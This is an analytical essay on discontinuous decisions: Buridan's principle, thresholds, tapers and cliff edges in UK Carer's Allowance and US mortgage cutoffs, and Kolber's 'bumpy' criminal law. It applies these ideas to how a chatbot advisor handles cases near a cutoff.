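A related argument concerns the time a decision takes. In *Buridan's Principle*, a paper first written in 1984, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (2012) imagines an ass that starts at some point x on the line between two bales of hay, at positions 0 and 1. Let A(x) be the position of the ass after t seconds. An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so A(0) = 0 and A(1) = 1. Lamport assumes, as physicists generally do, that the later position depends continuously on the starting position. A(x) therefore takes every value between 0 and 1, so from some starting points the ass has reached neither bale after t seconds. This is true for any t, including one long enough for the ass to starve.

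Lamport's general principle is that a discrete decision based on a continuous input cannot be guaranteed within a fixed time. He applies it to a driver who stops at an unguarded railway crossing and must decide whether to cross before the train comes. The driver crosses if he arrives early enough and waits if he arrives late enough. By continuity, some arrival times in between leave the car on the track when the train comes.

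The usual objection is that the driver could have a default, such as stopping whenever he can't decide. Lamport replies that the driver must then decide whether he is undecided, which is another discrete decision based on a continuous input. Others object that random disturbances would tip the balance, as they do for a ball on a knife edge. Lamport grants that noise makes it impossible to starve the ass on purpose. But if the ass starts slightly off the balance point, noise is as likely to push it onto that point as away from it, so it could still starve by accident.

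Branicky (1993), in *Why You Can't Build an Arbiter*, rigorously proved this for a device that has to report which of two buttons someone pressed first. He also showed that if the presses are ε seconds apart, the time the best possible device takes grows in proportion to ln(1/ε). Every tenfold reduction in the gap therefore adds the same delay, so long delays occur only when the presses are extremely close together. Lamport explains that computer designers now allow enough time for such decisions to make failures negligible. He thinks some earlier machines failed once or twice a week because their designers didn't know about the problem.

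### What carries over to a language model

The time problem mostly disappears in a digital computer. As Lamport points out, the voltage that represents a stored bit lies in one of two separate ranges, so the machine's ordinary decisions don't have continuous inputs. A chatbot receives text as tokens from a finite list, and the software picks the more probable answer by comparing two stored numbers. At a credit score of 620, where the margin is zero, a fixed rule can break the tie without delay. A model that reasons in writing is a little more like Buridan's ass, because it can reach an operator's length limit without making a recommendation.

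Although language models take in and produce discrete tokens, they compute with continuous embeddings, as *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (2026) describes. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) reports that pretrained models treat points between the embeddings of real words as meaningful, even though these points correspond to no text that anyone could type. We could therefore move gradually from the embeddings of a "wait" prompt to those of an "apply now" prompt of the same length, and the margin would pass through zero somewhere on the way. No real prompt has to lie near that point, so we can't infer from this how many users would come close to it.

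*Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) shows how this continuity restricts Transformers, the design behind most language models. A Transformer either can't learn some very simple sequences or must sometimes have "doubts", meaning that the most probable next token doesn't lead by a clear margin. The result assumes that the numbers encoding each token's position stay within a fixed limit, and a model may be able to get around this result by writing out its reasoning. A doubt takes no extra time. In the loan chatbot, it would be a margin close to zero, which the software turns into a confident "wait" or "apply now".

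### Graded answers, chance and "borderline"

Lamport notes that people can sometimes avoid the problem by not making a discrete choice, as when someone who can't choose between chocolate and vanilla ice cream has half of each. The loan chatbot could similarly forecast the chance of approval, or suggest an amount to borrow that rises with the credit score. Forecasts of 45% and 46% for two neighbouring applicants easily meet a reasonable bound. Each applicant still has to apply or not, so the jump moves from the chatbot's answer to their own decision. That is some improvement, because people who need the money more will apply at a lower forecast, so no single score separates those who apply from those who wait.

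A compromise can also be worse than either of the options it lies between. In *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to steer a simulated car around an obstacle in the middle of the road. Cars that started on the left steered left, and cars that started on the right steered right. A network whose steering changed continuously with the starting position had to steer somewhere in between when the car started in the centre, and drove it into the obstacle. The dangerous starting positions covered less than a centimetre, so tests from random positions almost never included them. The better of two continuous networks earned about the same average reward as a network that could jump between manoeuvres. When Zou and colleagues repeated the test with a real robot starting in the centre, the continuous network hit the obstacle and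 the network that could jump avoided it. Similarly, if an applicant needs $15,000 for a car, a chatbot's suggestion to borrow $7,500 may be worse than borrowing either the full amount or nothing.

A system that draws its yes-or-no answer at random can still meet the bound, because the probability of a yes can change gradually. Wu and colleagues object that the same person may then get different treatment each time. A person can also keep asking until they get the answer they want. An applicant at 600 has a 12% chance of being told "apply now" on each attempt, and a 47% chance of hearing it at least once in five attempts.

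The bound on chances also doesn't prevent similar people from getting opposite advice. Applicants at 619 and 621 have 47.5% and 52.5% chances of being told "apply now". If the chatbot draws separately for each of them, they get different answers half the time. Wu and colleagues analyse an alternative in which the software draws a random number r between 0 and 1 once, keeps it, and recommends "apply now" to everyone whose probability is at least r. These two applicants then get different answers only if r falls between 0.475 and 0.525, which happens 5% of the time. Asking again doesn't change the answer. But once r is drawn, the rule is an ordinary cutoff with a jump. Everyone's advice also depends on the same draw, which puts the cutoff near 600 if r is 0.12 and near 640 if r is 0.88.

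Wu and colleagues propose a compromise that groups cases randomly, using a procedure designed to keep similar ones together, and then draws a random cutoff for each group. Neighbours usually share a group and therefore a cutoff, though some are still separated. The overall share of people told to apply stays close to what the original probabilities imply. Whether people should accept a lottery over advice at all is a moral question that can't be settled mathematically.

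The chatbot could instead have a third answer, "borderline", for scores from 610 to 630, but its answer would then jump at both 610 and 630. The chain proof still applies. Even if "borderline" counts as halfway between the other two, different answers are at least ½ apart, so with L = 1 all cases less than ½ apart must get the same answer. Branicky likewise shows that his device remains impossible if it may also output "I don't know" or "flip a coin". In his notes on *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport mentions a 2008 newspaper article that proposed settling very close elections by coin toss, to avoid disputes over the exact count. He says only that the flaw will be obvious to anyone who knows the principle. Presumably, the parties would go to court over whether the result was close enough for a coin toss.

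Doctors already use a third answer of this kind. In Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), a doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below a "testing" threshold and treat without a test if it is above a higher "test-treatment" threshold. Between the two, the doctor should order a test and act on the result. The extra option replaces one threshold with two, but a calculation of gains and losses shows that it can still be well worth having.

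### What a wrong answer near the threshold costs

Suppose someone with a possible infection asks whether to go to hospital tonight, and p is the probability that it is serious. Compared with staying at home, going gains B if the infection is serious and costs C if it isn't. The average gain from going is

pB − (1 − p)C,

which is zero when p equals t = C/(B + C). The person should go if p is above t and stay at home if it is below. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, derive the same threshold, which they credit to Pauker and Kassirer, and write it as 1/(1 + B/H), where H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't have the disease. The rule is also standard in machine learning. *Minimax Lower Bounds for Cost Sensitive Classification* (2018) uses it for a program that diagnoses disease from gene data, where missing a sick patient is worse than a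 false alarm.

Choosing the wrong side of the threshold loses

|p − t|(B + C)

on average. If B = 9 and C = 1, the threshold is 0.1. For someone with p = 0.12, going to hospital gains 0.12 × 9 − 0.88 × 1 = 0.2, so wrongly staying at home loses 0.2. The formula gives the same result, since 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. For someone with p = 0.9 the loss would be 8, or 40 times as much. The loss shrinks to nothing as p approaches the threshold, where the two options are equally good.

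The average loss over all users also depends on how many of them are close to the threshold. *K-NN active learning under local smoothness assumption* (2020) uses the version with equal costs, in which a mistake loses |2p − 1|, to bound the total loss from mistakes near one half. By the same reasoning, if the advisor in the hospital example makes mistakes only when p is within 0.02 of the threshold, and 5% of users are that close, the average loss is at most 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 per user. The share could well be higher than 5%, since people who ask for advice tend to be in doubt.

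The loss to an individual can be large even when the average loss is small. Suppose 100 people with p = 0.12 are told to stay at home. On average, 12 of them have a serious infection and lose 9 each, or 108 in total. The other 88 avoid a pointless trip and save 1 each. The net loss is only 20, or 0.2 per person, because the savings offset most of the losses. Telling all 100 to go would have been slightly better on average, but the losses would have fallen on the 88 instead of the 12. An advisor that flips between the two answers at p = 0.12 therefore does little harm overall, but each flip changes who bears the loss.

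Under the formula, a flip does little harm only near the correct threshold. If the advisor switches at p = 0.5 when the threshold should be 0.1, a person at 0.49 gets the wrong answer and loses 3.9, despite being very close to the point where the advice changes. A tester who sees the recommendation flip near 0.5 therefore can't conclude that the two options were nearly equal.

The right threshold also depends on what the person values. Djulbegovic and colleagues let patients give the harms of treatment more or less weight than its benefits. If the burden of a trip to hospital is 2 for one person instead of 1, perhaps because she has nobody to look after her children, her threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.18. At p = 0.12 she should stay at home, while someone with the same symptoms and a burden of 1 should go. Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting an outcome twice. When the "disease"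 is the event that treatment should prevent, such as another blood clot, they compare the patient's untreated risk of that event with a different threshold, the harm of treatment divided by the proportion of events it prevents.

Suppose a test done before deciding detects 90% of serious infections, gives a false alarm in 10% of the other cases, and carries a burden of 0.05. With B = 9 and C = 1, testing first is the best option when p is between about 0.02 and 0.47. At p = 0.12 it gains 0.83 on average, compared with 0.2 for going straight to hospital. The improvement comes from the information in the test result, so an advisor that just says "borderline" provides no such gain unless the person then finds out more.

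### When a gradual response is the best one

Since mistakes near a threshold usually cost little on average, avoiding them may not be worth much effort. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* works out the best response when telling nearby cases apart is itself costly. The decision-maker faces a state s, such as how ill someone is, and chooses a response curve q(s), the probability of acting in each state. Acting has a negative payoff below the threshold and a positive one above it. The decision-maker also pays a cost proportional to the average of

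q′(s)² / (q(s)(1 − q(s))),

where q′(s) is the slope of the curve. A flat curve costs nothing, and a jump would cost an infinite amount. The Lipschitz bound forbids slopes above a limit, whereas this cost allows any finite slope at a price. The price of a given slope is about 25 times higher where q is 1% than where it is 50%, so, like the ratio measure that Dwork and colleagues offer, it gives more weight to changes in rare outcomes.

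Substituting q = (1 + sin w)/2 turns the problem into the motion of a pendulum that starts and ends at rest. The payoff acts as a sideways force that pushes one way below the threshold and the other way above it. The pendulum therefore speeds up and then slows down without turning back, and the matching response curve is S-shaped, flat at both ends and steepest in between. The proof assumes that all states are equally likely beforehand, that the payoff of acting never falls as the state rises, and that attending to the state is worthwhile. If it isn't worthwhile, the best policy is to ignore the state and always give the same answer.

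Higher stakes make the best curve steeper. In a simulation, multiplying the payoffs by eight roughly doubled the fitted sensitivity, from 7.8 to 15.8. The error rate in clear cases fell from about 21% to 1% at each end, and the threshold hardly moved. This is a reason not to use the same L for all advice, since a slope that suits a choice between two similar phone contracts would be too gentle for a decision about going to hospital.

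The result supports gradual advice only where nearby cases are hard to tell apart. For example, it is hard to judge exactly how ill someone is from a two-paragraph description, so an advisor may reasonably become more likely to say "go to hospital" as the description gets worse. But when a prompt states a credit score or an income, a competent model can tell 619 from 621 with almost no effort, and a fully informed decision-maker would typically use a cutoff. With the benefit that stops at an income of £204 a week, the payoff also jumps at the limit. Wrong advice to someone at £203 or £205 can cost the whole benefit, so the best advice changes abruptly there too.

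## Cutoffs in benefits and lending, and what good advice about them looks like

The UK government pays Carer's Allowance to people who spend at least 35 hours a week looking after someone with a disability. Savings and a partner's income don't affect it, but carers who earn more than £204 a week lose the whole payment. A rule like this, under which people lose the whole benefit if they go even slightly over a limit, is called a cliff edge.

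### A penny over the limit

In the financial year 2025/26, Carer's Allowance was £83.30 a week and the earnings limit was £196, counted after tax, National Insurance and certain expenses. A carer who earned £196 had £279.30 in total, but if she earned a penny more she lost the whole allowance and had £196.01. To get back to £279.30, she had to raise her earnings by more than 40%. Sayce (2025), in *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments*, calculates that someone on the minimum wage gained nothing from the first 6.8 hours she worked beyond 16 a week, on top of at least 35 hours of care.

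Many contributors to Sayce's review proposed a taper, which withdraws a benefit gradually as income rises. Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit for people of working age, already tapers by 55p for each extra pound of earnings. If Carer's Allowance, which is £83.30 a week, fell at the same rate once earnings passed £196, it would reach zero at earnings of about £347 a week (£196 + £83.30 / 0.55).

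The government has since chosen a steeper taper. Under the plan in HM Treasury's *Everyday fixes to make life easier for millions of Britons* (2026), carers will lose £1 of allowance for every £1 they earn above the limit, which is a rate of 100%. With the 2025/26 amounts, a carer's total weekly income under the three rules would be:

| Weekly earnings | Cliff edge | 100% taper | 55% taper |
|---|---|---|---|
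| £196.00 | £279.30 | £279.30 | £279.30 |
| £196.01 | £196.01 | £279.30 | £279.30 |
| £220.00 | £220.00 | £279.30 | £290.10 |
| £250.00 | £250.00 | £279.30 | £303.60 |
| £280.00 | £280.00 | £280.00 | £317.10 |
| £350.00 | £350.00 | £350.00 | £350.00 |

Lanyon (2026) explains in *End to Carer's Allowance cliff edge announced in Autumn Budget 2026* that the taper will not start until the 2030/31 tax year, so carers still face the cliff edge. A minister confirmed the 2030 date in a written answer on 1 December (UK Parliament, *Carers*, 2026). In 2026/27 the allowance is £86.45 a week and the earnings limit is £204 a week. Lanyon calculates that a carer earning £204 a week receives £4,495.40 a year in allowance and would lose all of it if her pay rose by a penny a week, or 52p a year. She would have to earn £290.45 a week to make up the loss.

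### Notches, kinks and bunching

Economists call a jump in the amount someone receives or pays a "notch", and a change in the rate a "kink". The cliff edge is a notch, because a carer's total income drops by £86.45 at the limit. The planned taper would replace it with two kinks. With this year's amounts, extra earnings would stop raising a carer's total income once earnings reached £204, and start raising it again at £290.45.

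Both kinds of rule give people a reason to stop at the cutoff. This leads to bunching, where more people earn just below the cutoff than a smooth distribution of earnings would contain. *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (Saez, 2010) found bunching at the first kink of a US tax credit for low earners, but only among the self-employed, who can more easily adjust what they earn or report. Just above a notch, there is a range of earnings where people would have more money if they earned less. For Carer's Allowance, this range runs from £204.01 to £290.45. *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (Kleven and Waseem, 2013) studied notches in Pakistan's income tax, and used the number of taxpayers in this range in Pakistan to estimate how many could not adjust their earnings or did not respond to the rule.

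A carer can easily end up in that range. According to the written answer in UK Parliament's *Carer's Allowance* (2026), the government bases the limit on 16 hours' work at the National Living Wage, the minimum wage for adults. At this year's rate of £12.71 an hour, 16 hours pays £203.36, which is 64p below the limit, so four more minutes of paid work would take her over it.

A 100% taper would probably leave much of the bunching in place. HM Treasury's promise that carers will no longer be worse off for earning more is accurate, but their total income would stay the same as their earnings rose from £204 to £290.45. A carer on the minimum wage could work nearly seven extra hours a week in that range for no extra money. At earnings of £250 she would have £290.45, compared with £250 under the present rule, but if she could choose her hours, she would have little financial reason to go from £204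 to £250. Under a 55% taper she would keep 45p of each additional pound.

### How small excesses became large debts

The cliff edge does the most damage to carers who don't know they have crossed it. Sayce describes a woman who worked 15 hours a week at the minimum wage. A rise in the minimum wage increased her pay by 4.9%, but the earnings limit rose by only 2.5%, which put her 15p a week over. By the time officials noticed, she owed more than £2,000, although her earnings above the limit came to less than £5 in total. In another case, holiday pay took someone £3 over the limit, and the resulting debt covered all 12 weeks of a temporary Christmas job.

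Such debts were common. Between 2019 and 2024, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit, detected an earnings-related overpayment for one in five claimants who had paid work. It examined only about half of the alerts it received from the tax authority, so the true share could be considerably higher. In February 2025, 86,900 people still owed money because they had earned above the limit.

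Sayce concludes that the cliff edge determined how large the overpayments were and how fast they grew, but did not itself cause them. Carers unknowingly went over the limit mainly because the rules for counting earnings were unclear. Suppose a carer earns £180 one week and £220 the next, and the limit is £204. If DWP averages the two weeks, she has earned £200 a week and keeps both payments. If it counts each week separately, she loses the second week's payment of £86.45. The law allowed averaging, but carers could not reliably predict whether officials would average their earnings or over what period. The UK Government's *Government Response to the Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (2025) accepts that the guidance officials used from 2015 to 2025 misrepresented the law for people with fluctuating earnings.

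Carers also faced penalties on top of the debts. The BBC's *Review of unpaid carer debts announced after damning report* describes a £50 charge for failing to declare a change in earnings properly, and says that The Guardian found hundreds of carers with convictions for benefit fraud. Sayce notes that the size of an overpayment partly determines whether DWP considers a criminal investigation. A carer who was a few pence over the earnings threshold could therefore build up a debt that also took her over the threshold for a possible criminal investigation.

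DWP began reassessing old cases in April 2026. In *Progress on responding to the recommendations from the Independent Review into overpayments*, Timms (2026) expects officials to review more than 200,000 cases and to reduce, cancel or refund the debts of around 25,000 carers.

### The case against a taper

The government accepted or partly accepted 38 of Sayce's 40 recommendations in November 2025, but said that a taper was probably several years away. Carer's Allowance runs on two old IT systems that are slow to change. Sayce had relayed some quicker ideas, such as having staff calculate a taper by hand, or checking earnings once at the end of the year and recovering only the amount above the limit. The government instead emphasised that it had already raised the limit. This helped carers who earned between the old limit and the new one, but as Sayce notes, a higher limit moves the cliff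 edge without removing it.

A more basic objection to a taper is that it might leave carers too little time to provide care. The UK Government's *Carer's Allowance Call for Evidence*, which sought public views on replacing the cliff edge in the summer of 2026, describes the earnings limit as an indirect way of ensuring that the disabled person gets the care they need. Under the 55% taper, someone on the 2025/26 minimum wage could work 28 hours a week on top of 35 hours of care and still receive a little of the allowance. Earnings, however, are a poor measure of how much time someone spends working. A carer paid £25.50 an hour reaches the £204 limit after eight hours, while one on the minimum wage can work twice as long. A limit on hours worked, which Sayce lists among the more radical options, would fit the purpose better, though officials would have to check people's hours.

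A taper also costs more than a cliff edge with the same limit, because it pays people who now get nothing. One question in the call for evidence was whether people would prefer the allowance to start falling at higher earnings and fall quickly, or to start at lower earnings and fall more slowly. Starting lower would save money, but some current claimants would receive less. For example, if the taper began at £150 and took 35p of each pound above that, a carer earning £204 would receive £67.55 instead of £86.45.

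Centre for Care's *DWP Carer's Allowance* (2026), a response from researchers at the University of Sheffield, rejects both options and asks for a much higher limit followed by a gradual taper. The researchers interviewed 20 welfare rights advisers, almost all of whom recommended abolishing the limit. They rank keeping the system affordable as the least important of five aims, a ranking that a finance ministry is unlikely to accept.

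Some people may find a taper harder to predict. A carer whose earnings stay well below £204 now knows exactly what she will receive, but under a taper the payment would change with every shift for anyone above the limit. About 17% of recipients have earnings, and two in five of those work hours that vary from week to week. Centre for Care therefore asks for online calculators and for real-time alerts when a change in pay is likely to affect the next payment. Mistakes would still cost carers far less, because with a 100% taper a carer who underestimates her earnings by £3 would repay at most £3 for that week, compared with £86.45 now.

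Many carers are also partly protected from the cliff edge. About two-thirds of Carer's Allowance recipients also get Universal Credit, which falls by £1 for every £1 of the allowance. If they lose the allowance, their Universal Credit normally rises by the same amount, provided they still qualify for its carer addition. The cliff edge is therefore mainly a problem for the other third. The protection has sometimes failed because DWP demanded repayment of the allowance without subtracting the Universal Credit it owed the carer. Sayce suggests that some carers could avoid the problem by claiming only Universal Credit, although Carer's Allowance currently comes with more generous National Insurance credits.

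### The 620 rule in mortgage lending

The threshold in the loan chatbot example, a credit score of 620, was for years a real cutoff in US mortgage lending. In the mid-1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders, advised lenders to be cautious about borrowers with scores below 620. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) studied how the number then became a rule of thumb among investors who bought riskier loans. The paper compared borrowers just above and just below 620, and testers can use the same method on an AI advisor.

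Loans just above the cutoff defaulted 10–25% more often than loans just below it, although the two groups had almost the same scores and we would expect those above 620 to repay very slightly better. Keys and colleagues argue that lenders could sell the loans above 620 more easily and so had less reason to check the borrowers carefully. Bubb and Kaufman (2014) dispute this in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, arguing that lenders had adopted 620 as a cutoff for their own checks and examined applicants below it more closely, whether or not they planned to sell the loan. On both accounts, lenders checked applicants just below 620 more carefully than those just above it, even though the two groups were about equally risky.

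Fannie Mae also made 620 the minimum score in Desktop Underwriter, the program lenders use to check whether Fannie Mae is likely to buy a loan. It removed this minimum for loan files created from 16 November 2025. The program now relies on its assessment of the applicant's overall risk, including factors such as debts, savings and the size of the down payment. Lenders can still set their own minimum scores.

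Without the minimum, the program still either approves a loan or refers it back to the lender, but the score at which the result changes now differs between applicants. Someone with large savings may get approval at 600, while someone with heavy debts may need 660. Neither can learn their threshold from a published number.

Desktop Underwriter also limits the debt-to-income ratio, the share of a borrower's monthly income that goes to debt payments. Fannie Mae raised this limit from 45% to 50% in 2017. A borrower who earns $6,000 a month and owes $3,060 in monthly payments is at 51%. She can get down to 50% by paying off a credit card with a minimum payment of $60. An advisor who told her only that her debts were too high would leave out the most useful fact, how small the necessary change is.

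Prices have cutoffs too. Fannie Mae charges lenders a fee that depends on the borrower's score and down payment, and lenders usually pass it on through the interest rate. In the schedule it introduced in May 2023, the basic fees for buying a home with a 20% down payment were:

| Credit score | Fee as a share of the loan | Fee on a $300,000 loan |
|---|---|---|
| 780 or more | 0.375% | $1,125 |
| 760–779 | 0.625% | $1,875 |
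| 740–759 | 0.875% | $2,625 |
| 720–739 | 1.25% | $3,750 |
| 700–719 | 1.375% | $4,125 |
| 680–699 | 1.75% | $5,250 |
| 660–679 | 1.875% | $5,625 |
| 640–659 | 2.25% | $6,750 |
| 639 or less | 2.75% | $8,250 |

Every boundary between two rows is a notch, though a much smaller one than being refused a loan. A borrower whose credit score rises from 639 to 640 saves $1,500 on a $300,000 loan, but a further rise to 659 saves nothing. The fee does not change at 620.

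### Advice that follows the consequences

Suppose a carer asks a chatbot whether to take on a regular extra shift that pays £12 a week. If she now earns £191, she should accept, because £203 is still below the limit. If she earns £193, the shift takes her to £205, and she gains £12 but loses £86.45, which leaves her £74.45 a week worse off. On money alone, the right advice changes from "yes" to "no" at current earnings of £192.

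A chatbot that changed its advice gradually would do worse than one that switches abruptly at £192. Suppose its chance of recommending the shift falls evenly from 100% at £182 to zero at £202. At £191 it wrongly advises 45% of carers to refuse, and each misses out on £12, an average loss of £5.40 per carer. At £193 it wrongly advises 45% to accept, and each loses £74.45, an average loss of £33.50 per carer. The chatbot that switches abruptly avoids both losses, and it breaks the Lipschitz bound only if the distance between cases leaves out the loss of the allowance.

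The advice should change abruptly at the limit only if the chatbot knows which earnings DWP will count. Suppose the official figure could be up to £10 above or below what the carer expects, with all values in that range equally likely. If she expects to earn £194 or less, she will not exceed the £204 limit. Each expected pound above £194 raises her chance of exceeding it by 5 percentage points, which costs her an average of £4.32 (5% of £86.45). Her expected income is highest at £194, so the chatbot should advise her to stay £10 below the limit. Small errors in this advice also matter less than errors about a known limit. If she aims for £196 instead, she loses about £6.65 a week on average.

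The advice changes again at higher earnings, but the consequences there are gradual. A carer who earns £204 a week would be £5.45 a week worse off if she moved to a job that paid £285, and £4.55 better off if it paid £295. She would break even at £290.45. The two offers are nearly the same, so her decision should depend more on travel costs, career prospects and how much time she can spare. A chatbot that told her to refuse the first offer but accept the second would hide how close both are to breaking even. It would do better to tell her how much she would gain or lose and explain what else to consider.

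Someone near the limit also needs more than a correct yes or no. If a carer earning £203 a week asks an unrelated question about her pay, the chatbot should tell her that she would lose her £86.45 allowance if she earned more than £1 extra. It can also look for ways to keep her under the limit. DWP deducts half of a carer's pension contributions from her earnings, so a carer who earns £207 and pays £6 a week into a pension counts as earning £204 and keeps the allowance. She should confirm this with DWP first, because one carer told Sayce that officials had said they sometimes count private pension contributions and sometimes don't.

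Warnings can also do harm. Centre for Care found that some carers who were entitled to the allowance and badly needed it did not claim it because they feared going over the limit. If a chatbot gave the same stern warning to someone who earns a steady £90 a week, she might give up almost £4,500 a year to avoid a risk she hardly faces. The warning can reasonably become more prominent gradually as earnings approach £204, unlike the recommendation about the shift.

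The chatbot also needs facts that the carer may not think to mention. If her household receives Universal Credit, losing the allowance may barely change its total income, and the advice to refuse the shift may be wrong. The chatbot must also use the current earnings limit, which was £151 in 2024/25, £196 in 2025/26 and £204 in 2026/27. In 2026/27, a chatbot using the previous year's limit would wrongly tell someone earning £200 that she had lost her allowance. As of September 2026, the government had not yet announced the limit for 2027/28. Once the taper starts, it will be wrong at any level of earnings to warn a carer that earning one more penny loses her the whole allowance.

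Outdated advice about mortgages can be just as costly. A chatbot that still treats 620 as Fannie Mae's minimum would tell a borrower at 615 to wait, although a lender might be able to approve her now. It should suggest that she ask a lender to run her details through the program, which would give a more reliable answer than any general rule about scores. Waiting could be worthwhile for a borrower at 638 who is borrowing $300,000 with a 20% down payment, because two more points would save her $1,500 under the 2023 fees. A borrower at 642 would need 18 more points to reach the next band, and would save $1,125 on the same loan. If her score is rising slowly and she has found a house she likes, she should probably go ahead.

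## Should recommendations change gradually?

A carer near the £204 earnings limit needs advice that switches abruptly, because her income does. Most facts that people bring to a chatbot have no official limit. An infection doesn't become serious at a particular tenth of a degree, so it seems arbitrary to send one person to hospital and tell another with nearly the same symptoms to stay in bed. The argument for gradual change goes like this:

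1. What justifies a recommendation, such as need, risk or blame, comes in degrees.
2. A response should track whatever justifies it.
3. So a small difference in need, risk or blame should make only a small difference to the response.

*The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (Kolber, 2016) develops this argument about punishment. Loan decisions seldom involve blame, but courts have much the same difficulty as the loan chatbot because they must give a yes-or-no verdict even though guilt and danger vary by degree.

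### Smooth and bumpy laws

Kolber calls the relationship between an input and an output smooth when a gradual change in the input causes a gradual change in the output, as with a dimmer switch. It is bumpy when a gradual change in the input sometimes has no effect and sometimes a dramatic one, as with an ordinary light switch. Smoothness is a stricter requirement than the Lipschitz bound, because Kolber also objects to the flat stretches on either side of a jump, where differences that matter have no effect.

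One of Kolber's examples is an Arkansas law under which someone who sells drugs within 1,000 feet of a school may get ten more years in prison. It makes no difference whether the sale took place 100 or 900 feet away, but at 1,001 feet the extra sentence no longer applies. The law in effect rounds the punishment someone deserves to the nearest available option, and Kolber calls the discrepancy between the deserved and actual punishment "rounding error".

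Kolber argues that both main theories of punishment favour smoothness. Retributivists want punishment in proportion to the seriousness of the offence. Consequentialists want the punishment that does the most good, and a longer sentence usually does more good when the offender is more dangerous. Kolber allows that consequentialists might sometimes prefer larger steps, because small increases in a sentence may deter nobody if nobody notices them. Warnings from a chatbot could have the same problem if they grow stronger by amounts too small for users to notice.

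Much of criminal law is bumpy, however. Edmund Staples, a mathematician, rented an office above a bank and began drilling through the floor. The law did not punish preparing a burglary, but an attempt could bring several years in prison. A California court held that Staples had attempted burglary but never identified when his preparations became an attempt. Trials also treat doubt about guilt bumpily. A jury that is almost certain must still acquit if it has a reasonable doubt, while a slightly more confident jury can expose the defendant to a life sentence. But before trial, a defendant with a 50% chance of getting ten years might well accept a plea bargain for five. Kolber asks why the law treats doubt smoothly in plea bargaining and bumpily at trial, but does not answer the question.

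Whether a law is bumpy is easy to confuse with whether it is a rule or a standard. "Driving above sixty miles per hour" is a rule, and "driving at an unsafe speed" is a standard. Both define a line, but neither determines the penalty for crossing it. A flat fine of $100 is bumpy with either wording, while a fine of $10 for each mile per hour over the limit is much smoother. Kolber finds the same confusion in the insanity defence. The traditional test was whether the defendant knew that the act was wrong, and a later test is whether he had "substantial capacity" to appreciate this. The newer wording may put the line in a better place, but a defendant who falls just short of it still loses the whole defence.

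Replacing "recommend applying from a score of 620" with "recommend applying if the borrower is reliable enough" in a chatbot's instructions turns a rule into a standard. The threshold becomes harder to find and may sensibly vary between borrowers, but the recommendation still flips when a borrower crosses it.

### Errors and small lies

Kolber (2021) argues in *Line Drawing in the Dark* that smooth laws also limit the damage when someone draws a line in slightly the wrong place. Smooth laws limit the damage from measurement errors too. If a speed camera reads two miles per hour too high and the limit is 60, a driver doing 59 pays $100 under the flat fine but only $10 under the graded one. However, the graded fine spreads the error over more people. A driver doing 80 pays $20 too much under it, but would pay the correct amount under the flat fine.

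Kolber thinks misplaced lines are common because the people who draw them often don't know what depends on them. If 100 women line up by height, nobody can sensibly say where "tall" begins without knowing whether it means tall enough to reach a certain shelf or to play professional basketball. Jurors have this problem when they must decide whether a reckless killing was manslaughter or murder, since courts ordinarily don't tell them what sentence would follow. A language model asked to mark a clinic's messages as "urgent" has the same problem, unless the clinic tells it what happens to urgent messages.

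Measurement error is a weaker reason to change yes-or-no advice gradually than it may seem. A home blood pressure reading may be off by several points, so the expected benefit of seeing a doctor rises gradually with the reading. But the best yes-or-no advice still switches at the point where that benefit becomes positive. The error is a reason for the chatbot to express less confidence near that point and to suggest measuring again, which may resolve the uncertainty.

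Sharp lines also let people gain a lot from a small lie. A dealer who sold drugs 990 feet from a school in Arkansas could avoid ten extra years in prison by convincing the court that he had stood 11 feet further away. Kolber suggests that the law could instead add one day in prison for each foot inside the boundary, so the same lie would save ten days. A dealer at 500 feet, who gains nothing from an 11-foot lie under the sharp rule, would save 11 days. A smooth rule therefore gives more people a reason to lie, but none of them gains much from a small lie.

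This argument applies only to advisors that control something the user wants, such as a chatbot that screens tenants or approves refunds. The loan chatbot only gives advice, so a borrower who tells it her score is 620 when it is 619 mostly misleads herself.

### Justifications that jump

Not all justifications come in degrees. If a tenant had until yesterday to appeal against an eviction, her right to appeal may have ended overnight. Kolber attributes a similar view of consent to the legal scholar Leo Katz, who holds that people either consent or they don't, much as they do when they put coins in a vending machine and choose a drink. Kolber takes no position on consent itself, but replies that a defendant's blame depends heavily on what the defendant believed about the other person's consent, and that people can hold such beliefs with more or less confidence.

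The reply also applies to advice. The tenant may not remember which day the eviction letter arrived, so a chatbot can be more or less confident that she still has time to appeal. But once she finds the dated envelope, gradual advice would be a mistake, and the chatbot should say plainly whether she can appeal.

Some jumps disappear when we add a missing input. Kolber imagines two equally drunk drivers, Lucky and Unlucky, who take the same route home. Lucky gets home without hurting anyone, and Unlucky kills a skateboarder. If only recklessness counts, punishing Unlucky much more is a jump. If harm also counts, punishment changes smoothly, because Unlucky would have deserved less for hitting a dog and still less for hitting a street sign. Kolber accepts that we can't use smoothness to decide whether harm should count.

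This concession weakens the argument more than he suggests. Anyone defending a jump can look for an input that jumps in the same place, and requiring smoothness doesn't settle which inputs are legitimate. The Lipschitz bound has the same gap because it depends on a choice of distance. For a carer at the earnings limit, the extra input is the allowance she would actually lose if she earned more. It would be much harder to find a comparable input that changes between credit scores of 619 and 620 when no lender uses 620 as a cutoff.

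Eisenberg, in *Discontinuities in Criminal Law*, starts from the premise that smooth relationships are preferable, but argues that legal doctrine and practice make them hard to achieve. She adds that the law's classification of inputs and outputs is open to dispute and creates discontinuities that are hard to resolve. This is a weaker claim than saying that jumps are good, but it raises a serious problem for advice. Before we can ask whether advice changes gradually, we have to put the possible answers in order, and the right order depends on the illness. "Ring your doctor in the morning" is almost as bad as "stay at home" for someone having a stroke, but for someone with a sore throat it may be better than either "stay at home" or "go to hospital now", even though it seems to be halfway between them.

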